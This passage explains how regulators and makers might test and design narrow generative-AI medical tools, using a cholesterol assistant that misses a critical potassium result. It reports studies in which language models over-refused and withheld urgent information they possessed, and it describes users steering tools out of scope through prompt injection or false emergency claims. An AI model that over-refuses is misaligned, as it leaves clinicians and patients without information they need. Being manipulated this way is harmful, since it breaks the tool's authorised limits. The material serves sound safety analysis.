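The maker also controls only part of the tool's scope. Many such products run on a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that another company may have trained. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the foundation model can influence what the finished product refuses to discuss, while the product's maker may know little about how that model works. An update from the model's developer could therefore remove a working potassium warning or add an untested one.

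Some makers restrict the model more firmly. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a language-model device that FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. Users would find it hard to steer a fixed protocol outside its scope, but the protocol will cover potassium only if someone included it.

### FDA's discussion paper

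On 18 August 2026 FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. FDA says the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance". It proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Covington also notes that FDA did not say which language-model functions count as devices, so a tool that meets the four US criteria for exemption might fall outside the scheme.

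FDA suggests placing each function on a grid with two axes. The first is what the function does, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four steps: giving information that doesn't direct action, directing action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on this axis and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information.

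On this grid, the list of cholesterol drugs probably sits fairly low, because a second-best statin rarely does immediate harm. A potassium warning sits much higher, because it prompts urgent action and a mistake could be fatal. FDA would judge how directive a message is by its substance, even if it avoids words like "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make it less directive. That would close a loophole that COCIR complained about in Europe, where a maker can lower a device's class by using softer wording. FDA suggests asking for more evidence as the risk rises.

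According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA notes that the same output may carry different risks for a patient and a professional, or for a generalist and a specialist.

### How FDA would test these tools

FDA loosely based its tests on how physicians are trained and evaluated. No one can test a language model on every question, just as no one examines a new doctor on every patient they might meet. The maker would first run *benchmarks*, which are reusable tests that need no live patients, and then confirm the results under realistic conditions. It could do this by using records of past patients, running the tool silently in a clinic, or in some cases conducting a prospective study.

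The maker would run the benchmarks on the finished product, with its instructions and filters in place, and "not the foundation model standing alone". This is important for out-of-scope hazards because a model that detects hyperkalaemia every time when tested alone may never mention it once the maker has instructed it to discuss only cholesterol.

FDA lists ten elements to test, and three of them concern safety. Innolitics gives the fullest account:

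- *Recognising and escalating danger.* Testers would check how soon the tool urges someone to act as a case develops, and whether it wrongly reassures them. Failing to escalate and escalating needlessly would both count against it, because needless alarms lead to unnecessary care, anxiety and, in time, less trust.
- *Keeping within scope.* Testers would try to draw the tool out of its role with trick questions, emotional pressure, long conversations that wander, and *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in text that the model will read. The tool would also fail through *over-refusal*, by declining something it should have answered.
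- *Deferring when uncertain.* The tool should show how sure it is and leave the decision to a clinician when it doesn't know. Sounding certain about contested or outdated information would be a safety failure.

### The potassium result under the three tests

A doctor opens the rebuilt cholesterol tool for the patient whose result of 6.9 no one has acknowledged. The FDA has set no pass marks, so the grades below are only predictions.

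| Tool's response | Escalating danger | Keeping within scope | Deferring when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists statins and nothing else | Fails | Passes | Nothing to assess |
| Declines to comment when the doctor asks whether 6.9 is dangerous | Fails | Open: correct refusal or over-refusal | Defers, but gives no reason for concern |
| "Potassium 6.9, not acknowledged. Could be a false reading. Please review urgently." | Passes | Open | Passes |
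| "Life-threatening hyperkalaemia. Give intravenous calcium." | Passes if the reading is real | Fails | Fails |

In the first response, the tool does exactly what its maker promised but leaves the patient in danger. A maker that tested only for scope would count this response as a success.

The third response is the best for the patient, but its grade for scope depends on how scope is defined. The warning is a breach if scope limits the subjects a tool may mention, but not if it limits only the decisions a tool may help with, because the tool has given no advice on treating the patient's potassium level. The maker can remove the doubt by including such warnings in the tool's intended use and testing them.

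Deferring can also conflict with escalating, because a cautious model could keep quiet about the potassium reading on the grounds that it might be false. Deferring properly means reporting the reading along with the doubt, since the doctor can resolve that doubt and the model can't.

The harder case comes in the next message, when the doctor asks, "How much calcium should I give?" The warning has now led the conversation into emergency treatment, which is the kind of drift that the scope test should catch. The tool can reasonably refuse to answer if it tells the doctor where to find the hospital's emergency protocol. Saying just "I can only discuss cholesterol" would be strange so soon after the warning.

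An exception for emergencies also gives users a way around the limits. If the instructions read "stay on cholesterol unless the patient is in danger", anyone who wants dosing advice on another drug can claim that the patient is in danger. The exception is safer if only a result in the record can trigger it, although someone could still insert false text there.

A more basic problem, according to Lenz, is that FDA doesn't discuss how makers should write design requirements for a tool with such varied outputs. A device's design requirements normally determine the criteria for passing its tests, so if they don't say the tool must mention a critical potassium level, no test will fail when the tool omits it.

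### What commenters told FDA

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA had received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, by the time the comment period closed on 19 October or soon after.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made the comment most relevant to scope. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA for clear criteria that account for the harm of both too much and too little escalation. The Chamber also worries that abrupt cutoffs on the risk grid would lead makers to design around the cutoffs instead of the actual risk. For example, a maker could stay in the low-risk corner by leaving out the potassium warning.

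The Chamber also wants FDA to test specific tasks under the intended use, such as recognising when escalation is warranted, and to avoid broad claims that a tool is "competent". That is sensible, but the result depends on who chooses the tasks. The maker of a cholesterol tool could list choosing a statin, checking for interactions and explaining side effects, and the tool could pass every test without being shown a dangerous potassium level. Task-specific testing covers out-of-scope hazards only if FDA requires every list to include escalation.

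Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers' groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for these tools. Their case is especially strong for the tools' hidden instructions, which a hospital may never see.

### Do language models leave out urgent information?

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores each model response separately for harm from omissions, on a scale of 0 to 4, and harm from wrong or dangerous statements, on a scale of 0 to 3. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 clinical scenarios and ran each one ten times on six models, which produced 3,600 responses.

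Most of the scenarios came in pairs, with one version from a patient and the other from a doctor. In one pair, a patient has ten days' supply of alprazolam left and can't find a doctor who will prescribe more. Alprazolam is a sedative, and stopping it suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all five graded responses to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned about the danger of stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same problem, it gave a schedule all five times.

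Five of the six models left out more for patients than for doctors, by an average of 0.38 points. Gringras excluded the sixth, GPT-5.2, from this comparison because many of its responses were blank. A more detailed check of eight pairs counted how often the models included each action the scenario called for. When an action was likely to conflict with the model's safety training, such as giving the dosing schedule, the models included it 69% of the time for patients and 82% for doctors. For other actions, the figures were 71% and 73%. The models seem to have had much of the missing information but withheld it because of how the question was framed.

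The patient and doctor versions also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the gap isn't purely about who was asking. Gringras chose scenarios that had already triggered caution in at least four models, so the numbers don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study.

A cholesterol tool for doctors wouldn't face the same problem with patients. The study is still relevant because a change in framing altered what the models passed on, and an instruction to discuss only cholesterol is a much stronger frame than any Gringras used. All the models ran under the instruction "You are a helpful AI assistant", so the experiment doesn't show what they would do in a restricted role.

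One AI grader, using a detailed checklist, found some omission harm in 551 responses. A second, using simpler rules, gave 477 of those a perfect score for omissions. Two physicians who applied the simpler rules agreed with the second grader about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the discrepancy to the rules, which are lenient towards a refusal that directs the user to help. Under rules like these, a cholesterol tool could answer "please check the blood results elsewhere" and score well on escalation without mentioning the 6.9. FDA would let an independent AI grade its escalation tests, but a grader with lenient rules would make the same mistake even if it were independent.

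GPT-5.2 shows that a tool can also be silent by accident. It gave blank responses to a third of the doctors' questions but to none of the patients', almost always because it had reached its output length limit. A doctor who gets no warning can't tell whether the tool was deliberately restricted or had a technical fault.

### Omissions in ordinary consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used more typical cases. Its 100 cases came from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, with the details altered to protect patients. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for how much good or harm each would do. The current results cover 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before answering.

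Following the AI's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a needed test or referral that the AI didn't mention. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

These figures probably overstate how dangerous the omissions were. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Most of the cases were also puzzling outpatient problems of low urgency, unlike a potassium of 6.9.

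Wu and colleagues asked models for comprehensive advice, whereas a cholesterol tool has a narrow role. Such a tool should leave out most of a specialist's recommendations, so a fair test of it would count only the dangerous omissions. But they also found that a short prompt encouraging complete answers improved the general-purpose models' scores. If it did so by reducing omissions, an instruction to ignore everything except cholesterol could plausibly increase them, including the dangerous ones.

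A warning also fails if the doctor overlooks it. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, with and without AI. Access to AI improved the plans, but the doctors often left out good recommendations the model had given them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Gringras cites a similar result from a trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people using language models did no better than a control group, although the models alone identified the condition 94.9% of the time. A doctor could just as easily overlook a potassium warning in the fourth paragraph of an answer about statins.

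Models may also misjudge urgency even when that is all they are asked to assess. Gringras cites a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that found 52% *under-triage*, which means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. A maker therefore can't assume that its model would flag every emergency if the restrictions were lifted.

### Refuse everything out of scope, or add a safety check?

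A tool can be designed to refuse or redirect any request outside its role. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends this for language-model features in regulated products, even when the out-of-scope advice would be technically correct, because giving it could still breach regulations or professional norms. Zhou's main example is an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform and should decline if a user asks for a diagnosis.

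There is a good case for keeping a tool strictly within its scope. The maker has evidence only for the narrow task, and a strict boundary is easier to test and to defend against manipulation. Doctors can also learn what to expect from a tool that always behaves the same way. Innolitics advised makers in 2024 to restrict inputs and outputs so that nobody could turn a cleared device into ChatGPT.

A tool can refuse or redirect only the questions it is asked, and a doctor who asks the cholesterol tool to recommend a statin hasn't asked about potassium. Zhou counts an omission as an error only when an expert would consider the missing fact necessary for the *intended task*. High potassium doesn't affect the choice of statin, so by that definition the tool has made no error in leaving it out. The approach suits Zhou's assistant, which helps staff use software, much better than it suits a tool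 that reads patients' records.

The other design keeps the main tool strictly limited and adds a separate safety check that is allowed to warn of any serious danger. The closest published system is a *guardrail*, a second model that evaluates the first one's answers. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes one that labels each answer safe or unsafe and explains why. The guardrail assesses medical safety separately from compliance, so omitting a warning about an urgent condition counts as a safety failure, while diagnosing or prescribing beyond an authorised role counts as a compliance failure.

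Because compliance and safety are judged separately, the maker can see the conflict in the potassium case. A list of statins with no warning would pass on compliance but could fail on safety, if the guardrail has access to the blood results. The advice "Give intravenous calcium" might fail on compliance but pass on safety. The maker still has to decide what happens when the two verdicts disagree.

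The three versions of MedGuard had average F1 scores between 82.3% and 87.4% on the team's own benchmark. (F1 combines the share of problems that a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) These scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms there would be when the danger is rare. If a guardrail caught 87% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 13% of safe ones, its F1 would be 87% on a test with equal numbers of each. But if only one answer in 1,000 left out an urgent warning, the guardrail would probably catch it and would also flag about 130 answers that were fine. MedGuard also labels an answer unsafe when it lacks the information to be sure, which is prudent but adds to the false alarms.

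Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's advice could reduce harmful errors, and that combinations of models from different companies did better than models from a single company checking their own work. But the gains depended on a strong model making the final review, and some combinations made the advice worse. Adding a weak reviewer to a good tool might therefore do more harm than good.

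Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried a tool called AI Consult with real patients. The tool runs in the background during a visit, uses an OpenAI model to check the clinician's notes and decisions, and interrupts only when it finds a possible problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who rated the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

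OpenAI took part in the study, and the gains depended on active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. Fewer errors in the notes also don't prove that patients recovered better. Still, the study shows that a checker that gives no alert most of the time can improve clinicians' decisions when it does give one. AI Consult could comment on any part of the visit, so the study is weaker evidence for a checker that is added to a narrow tool and warns only of grave dangers.

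The separate check fits the potassium case better than refusal does, because it runs even when no one asks a question. The maker can also test the two jobs separately, setting strict limits on the cholesterol assistant and measuring the checker's rate of false alarms. The drawback is that the checker is a second medical product, which needs its own evidence and may count as a separate device.

The checker can flag a dangerous potassium level with a simple cut-off in ordinary code instead of a language model, and users can't change the result by arguing with it. A language model is more useful when the danger is described in free text, such as a nurse's note that the patient has had crushing chest pain since breakfast. Its mistakes are also hardest to predict with free text, so the maker would have to test the checker on real notes before letting it interrupt a doctor.

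## Choosing whether and how to warn

Anyone who adds a separate safety check must still decide which dangers deserve a warning and how forceful each warning should be. This reference proposes the following rule, a simplification of its own that no regulator or hospital has adopted:

Warn when *p* × *r* × *B* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *H* + *E*

### What the letters mean

- *p* is the chance that the hazard is real, given that the tool has signalled it. For a tested tool, this is the positive predictive value.
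- *r* is the added chance that someone acts because of the warning. If staff would have treated 60 out of 100 such patients in time anyway, and the warning raises that to 75, *r* is 0.15.
- *B* is the benefit to the patient when someone acts, minus any harm from the treatment.
- *C* is the cost of handling the alert, whether it is true or false.
- *H* is the expected harm from a false alarm, averaged to include the false alarms that nobody acts on.
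- *E* is the loss of attention to other alerts.

The left side is the expected benefit of a warning and the right side is its expected burden, so both need the same unit. In the examples below, one point is worth a minute of a doctor's time. Measuring a patient's life this way is uncomfortable, but a hospital that limits its alerts already weighs patients' lives against doctors' time without writing down the figures.

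Solved for *p*, the rule is that a warning is worth sending when *p* is greater than (*C* + *H* + *E*) ÷ (*r* × *B* + *H*).

*C* is easy to underestimate because acting on a warning can take much longer than closing it. Khan and Schnipper cite a large health system where hospital staff received 53,106 interruptive alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them in total. That is five seconds each, roughly the time it takes to close a message. A doctor who takes a potassium warning seriously may spend ten minutes finding the ward's number and arranging another blood test, and *C* should include that time.

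The best evidence on *E* is indirect. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, according to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019). Staff did not pay more attention to the other kinds of alert. Acceptance stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-order warnings and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy warnings. If removing thousands of alerts a month restores so little attention, *E* is probably small for a rare warning, though adding alerts may reduce attention more than removing them restores it.

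The rule leaves out the maker's costs for building, testing and registering the warning, which a full calculation would spread over all expected warnings. It also doesn't account for hazards the tool misses, so a tool that satisfies the rule still needs a limitation notice.

### Worked numbers for 1,000 patients

Suppose 0.5% of patients have a hazard, and a tool detects it with 90% sensitivity. Of 1,000 patients, five have the hazard, and the tool flags 4.5 of them on average. The number of false alarms depends on the tool's specificity.

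To apply the rule, suppose also that *r* is 0.2, *B* is 1,000 points, *C* is 2, *H* is 30 and *E* is 1. These invented values describe a fairly serious hazard whose false alarms lead to some unnecessary tests.

| | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | About 50 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right (*p*) | 8% | 31% |
| Expected benefit per alert | 17 points | 62 points |
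| Expected cost per alert | 31 points | 24 points |
| Result | Don't warn | Warn |

The minimum *p* here is about 14%. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the false alarms and reverses the decision.

A low probability of harm (*p*) doesn't always rule out a warning. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested alerts for patients whose predicted risk of attempting suicide within 30 days was at least 2%. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so nearly all the alerts were about people who would not have attempted suicide in that time. But the alert only prompted the clinician to ask about suicide, so a false alarm should do little harm, and the benefit of preventing a suicide is very large. The trial could not show whether the alerts prevented any suicides, because it recorded no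 suicide attempts in either group.

### When the laboratory has already phoned

In the second column of the table, an *r* of 0.2 means that one correct warning in five leads to action that would not have happened otherwise. If the laboratory has already phoned the ward and staff are treating nearly every patient with the hazard, *r* could fall to 0.02. The expected benefit would then fall from 62 points to 6, well below the 24 needed to justify the warning, even though the hazard is just as real. With these numbers, a warning is worth sending only if *r* is at least 0.08.

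A phone call doesn't always reduce *r* that much. *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management* (Wongkrajang, Leelanuwatkul and colleagues, 2025) covers one month of results from 2018 at Thailand's largest referral hospital. The laboratory phoned through 98.8% of its critical potassium results, but staff treated or investigated the patient within 30 minutes in only about 30% of those cases. In another 63%, they only monitored the patient during that time. Some of this waiting was probably reasonable, since the hospital counted any potassium above 5.9 mmol/L as critical, and most of the critical results were too low rather than too high. Responses were slower in a South African study, *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting*, which found that clinicians acknowledged only two-thirds of critical results within 24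 hours.

These delays leave room for a second warning to help, but trials of automated messages about critical results have been disappointing. In *Real-time clinical alerting* (2010), Etchells, Adhikari and colleagues randomised 165 critical results so that either a computer paged the responsible doctor or a technician phoned the ward as usual. The median response time was 16 minutes with paging and 39.5 minutes without, but the times varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. The same group's *Real-time automated paging and decision support for critical laboratory abnormalities* (2011) tested text messages to doctors with treatment advice available online. Doctors completed half of the recommended actions whether the system was on or off, so *r* was about zero there. Both studies are more than 15 years old, and smartphones have changed since then, but the South African hospital's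 automatic text messages were no faster than phone calls either.

In a later trial by Wilson and colleagues, doctors stopped a drug that might harm the kidneys for 61.1% of patients after an alert, compared with 55.9% without one. That gives an *r* of about 0.05, so a maker who assumes that every correct warning leads to action could overestimate the benefit twentyfold.

A tool can estimate *r* better by checking what has happened since the result came in. If someone has ordered a repeat potassium test or intravenous calcium, a warning will add almost nothing. If the laboratory has phoned but the record shows no response after an hour, a reminder may still help.

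### Out of scope, the answer is a range

Nobody has measured most of these inputs for hazards outside a tool's scope. Suppose that between 2 and 20 of every 1,000 patients scanned by the haemorrhage detector have a mass, and that its tumour signal detects between 50% and 90% of masses with a specificity between 90% and 99%. None of these assumptions is extreme, but *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 65%.

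With a minimum *p* of 14%, the rule supports silence at the low end of that range and a warning at the high end. Choosing the midpoint would hide this uncertainty. Until the maker has tested the signal, it can look for a form of warning whose false alarms do so little harm that even a low *p* justifies it.

### Six possible responses

| Response | What it asserts | Whom it reaches | How it fails |
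|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing, but users may infer that all is well | Nobody | The danger goes unmentioned |
| Standing limitation notice | The tool does not check for this | Every user | Users stop reading it, and it gives no information about this patient |
| Source fact, repeated without interpretation | The laboratory reported this value | Whoever has the tool open | The reader overlooks it or assumes that someone else is dealing with it |
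| Message to the responsible clinician | This patient may need attention | The doctor or nurse in charge of the patient, if the record is up to date | It goes to someone off duty or to an unread inbox |
| Interruptive alert | This matters more than the current task | Whoever is using the tool | The user closes it unread or can't act on it |
| Block on the order | This order should not go ahead | The person placing the order | It delays treatment that the patient needs |

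The responses lower in the table are generally harder to ignore, so they tend to raise *r*, but they also raise *C* and often *H*. A maker can combine some of these responses, and can add a limitation notice to any of the others. More forceful wording can change whether FDA regulates the message as a device function.

A warning can repeat the potassium result from its source, but the tumour signal has no source outside the software, so there is nothing to repeat. The maker would be making a claim about the patient by displaying a raw tumour score, even without adding a comment.

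Blocking an order makes sense only if the order itself is dangerous. A hospital might reasonably block a potassium supplement for a patient whose potassium is 6.9 mmol/L. Blocking the statin would not protect the patient's heart rhythm, and it would force the doctor to deal with the message before finishing an unrelated task.

### Interruptive alerts and severity tiers

Interrupting people does get more of them to act. In the trial by Walsh and colleagues, neurology clinicians saw either a pop-up or a small "elevated suicide risk score" label that showed the same message if they moved the cursor over it. They decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the label. They documented an assessment in 22% of pop-up visits, only about half of those in which they had decided to do one, and in 4% of label visits. Some clinicians may have chosen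 to assess just to get past the pop-up.

Most research on the form of alerts concerns prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. Randomised trials reported a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies (50 of 56). Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and no randomised trial tested passive alerts, which need no response.

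If every alert interrupts, users can't easily tell which ones matter. *Tiering* makes more serious alerts more forceful. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service in 2004 and 2005. One displayed all interactions the same way, while the other sorted them by severity and blocked the most dangerous combinations. Prescribers complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other.

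Compliance with the most severe alerts was 100% at the hospital with tiered alerts and 34% at the other, but the tiered hospital used hard stops for these alerts, which didn't let the order through. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because prescribers could override them at both hospitals. Compliance with those was 29% at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so tiering may not explain the whole gap.

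Later attempts to focus on severe interactions have had mixed results. After Bayview removed its intermediate alerts, staff accepted 3.9% of the remaining interaction alerts, up from 2.1%. Even that small rise may have come from removing the alerts staff ignored most. Bayview's software also displayed every alert in the same font and colour, so the severe ones still didn't stand out.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units in 2018 and 2019 was more successful. When the units showed alerts only for interactions that were dangerous in intensive care, the number of high-risk combinations given to patients fell by 12%. Four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so part of the improvement may have come from having alerts at all.

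### The hard stop that worked too well

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a trial that the epidemiologist Brian Strom led and published in 2010. It concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together greatly increase the risk of bleeding. The researchers built a "nearly hard stop" that blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both.

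Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part between August 2006 and February 2007. Those who met the block didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% under the hospital's usual arrangements. The university's ethics board had at first resisted the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be wrong. After six months the board stopped the trial because four patients who needed one of the two drugs had received it late, though none of them came to harm.

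The block raised *r* by about 0.44, a huge effect for an alert, but there was roughly one delay for every 50 times it appeared. Strom considered this drug interaction one of the very few proven to matter, and a block based on an untested signal would be much harder to justify. Afterwards the hospitals had a pharmacist phone the prescriber, which takes more work but lets the prescriber explain why a patient needs both drugs.

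Designers have since used milder hard stops. Doctors could get past the blood pressure alerts studied by Samal and colleagues in 2021 and 2022 by accepting the advice, deferring it or giving a reason. The alerts appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, often before doctor and patient had spoken. One doctor asked for the removal of an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". A cholesterol tool that required an answer about potassium before showing any statins would probably get similar complaints.

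### Filtering out false alerts

Recent work has tried to reduce false alarms by using more of the patient's record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before.

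Masud and colleagues suggest that the software could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts. The lower figure is easier to defend because it counts only patients who received the drug after the allergy was on record. The higher figure also includes earlier doses, one of which may have caused the reaction. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that patients who received the drug tolerated it.

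Some hospitals go further and use machine learning. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a set of case studies from health care leaders, describes a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older software. Its alerts were also five times more likely to be clinically relevant. *Beyond Human Error*, a review of drug safety in intensive care, cautions that most evidence for this kind of filtering comes from simulations, and it calls for trials to show that filtered alerts are as safe as unfiltered ones.

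Filters that learn from which alerts doctors accepted in the past are risky for rare warnings. If doctors have habitually closed a certain kind of message unread, the filter may learn to hide it even when it is correct. A potassium warning that appears twice a year would also give the filter almost no data to learn from. It is safer to filter out-of-scope warnings by facts about the patient, such as whether someone has already repeated the test, and to exempt them from filters based on past clicks.

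Filtering also raises the question of who may correct the underlying record. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* notes that software could suggest downgrading a recorded allergy after the patient has tolerated a related drug. Downgrading it would stop the false alarms in every system that reads the record, but a mistaken downgrade would affect all of those systems too.

### Applying the rule to the potassium result

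The main uncertainty about *p* is whether the patient's potassium is really 6.9. *A New Perspective to Longstanding Challenges with Outpatient Hyperkalemia* (Chiu, Garg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study from Singapore in which 1,362 of 1,575 repeat tests were normal after a first result above 5.5. If all of those first results were false, *p* would be 14%. That is probably too low for a result of 6.9, because the study included much milder results and some patients' potassium may really have fallen in the eight days allowed for the repeat test.

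The table uses 14% and 90% for *p*, and 0.02 and 0.2 for *r*. The benefit is 10,000 points, ten times as high as before, because prompt treatment may save the patient's life. *C* and *E* are still 2 and 1. A false "Please review urgently" causes 30 points of harm, from an unnecessary blood test and electrocardiogram. A false "Treat now" causes 300 points of harm, because someone might give insulin to a patient who doesn't need it.

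| Assumptions | Expected benefit | Cost of "Please review urgently" | Cost of "Treat now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 14%, *r* = 0.02 | 28 | 29 | 261 |
| *p* = 14%, *r* = 0.2 | 280 | 29 | 261 |
| *p* = 90%, *r* = 0.02 | 180 | 6 | 33 |
| *p* = 90%, *r* = 0.2 | 1,800 | 6 | 33 |

Asking for a review is clearly worthwhile in three rows and roughly breaks even in the other. "Treat now" is far from worthwhile in the first row and barely worthwhile in the second. It could be the better message if it made doctors much more likely to act, but nobody has shown that it would, and the softer message already includes what they need to do first.

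The best warning is a message to the clinician responsible for the patient, with the laboratory's result repeated inside the cholesterol tool. If that clinician doesn't answer within a set time, an interruptive alert to the doctor using the tool is a reasonable backup, because that doctor may be the only person looking at the patient's record. If the cholesterol tool can't send messages or identify who is on duty, the hospital's main record system should send the warning, and the tool should show only the result and its limitation notice.

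### Applying the rule to the tumour signal

A radiologist will read the scan anyway and find most visible masses without help, so *r* is small. Suppose it is 0.03, so that 3 out of 100 correct signals lead the radiologist to a mass they would have missed. A second look is quick, and a false alarm can be dismissed at that point, so let *C* be 1, *H* be 2 and *E* be 0.5. If *B* is 1,000, the minimum *p* is about 11%. This falls within the plausible range of 1% to 65%, so we still can't tell from the rule whether to warn.

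The maker should therefore test the signal silently before displaying it, as Walsh and colleagues did with their suicide risk model before the trial. Meanwhile, adding a note about dense masses to each bleed flag is still worthwhile, because the note doesn't depend on an untested score.

The case is different when the software has already written an explicit "possible mass" into a file, because staff may come across it at any time. The hospital should send this finding, labelled as untested, to the radiologist rather than to an emergency doctor, who is less able to check the scan and would face a much higher *H*.

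### What to settle before deployment

The hospital should assign the warning to a role, such as the doctor on call for the patient's ward, and name a backup in case nobody answers. *Push notifications for critical labs results*, a pilot study in an intensive care unit, reports that laboratory staff often attributed slow communication to phoning the wrong clinician or not getting a call back. Automated warnings will also go to the wrong clinician if the software relies on an outdated contact list.

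The hospital also needs to match the tool's cut-off to its laboratory's rules for phoning results. These rules vary a great deal, so a maker that ships one fixed cut-off will duplicate calls in some hospitals and leave gaps in others. Chiu and colleagues report that laboratories in Ontario phone about an outpatient's potassium at any hour if it is above 6.6, but only between 8 am and 8 pm if it is slightly lower. A warning from the tool could make a real difference to a patient with a potassium of 6.4 at 9 pm, who might otherwise wait until morning, whereas a result of 6.9 should already have triggered a call.

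The laboratory standard ISO 15189 requires laboratories to record who received a critical result, when they acknowledged it and any difficulty in reaching them, according to Wongkrajang and colleagues. If the tool can read that record, it can avoid repeating a warning that someone has already dealt with. The tool's own log should record what it detected, what it displayed and to whom, how they responded, and the final diagnosis. It should also include signals that the tool suppressed, so that people can check whether any of them pointed to real dangers.

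Xie and colleagues advise managers to monitor response times, reasons for overrides and patients' later safety, rather than rely on the override rate alone. Somebody has to be responsible for reading the log, and the hospital should decide how often they read it.

The maker and its customers should agree in advance how much evidence will trigger a review of the tool's scope. Suppose they follow up 20 tumour signals and confirm four masses. The estimate of *p* is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, which includes the 11% minimum. If they confirm 20 masses out of 100 signals, the interval narrows to about 13% to 29%, entirely above the minimum. The maker should then start a formal study and apply to add tumours to the intended use. The study must include scans that the software didn't flag, to measure how many tumours it misses.

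The contract should let the maker receive the hospital's final diagnoses in a form that protects patients' privacy. The review should also happen early if a patient is seriously harmed after a signal nobody saw, or if radiologists start relying on bleed flags to find tumours. If the whole interval falls below the minimum, the maker should stop developing the warning and tell hospitals why, so nobody keeps treating the signal as a clue.

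The cholesterol tool's maker can include the warning in the intended use from the start, without waiting for 100 potassium results, and test whether the message reaches the right doctor.
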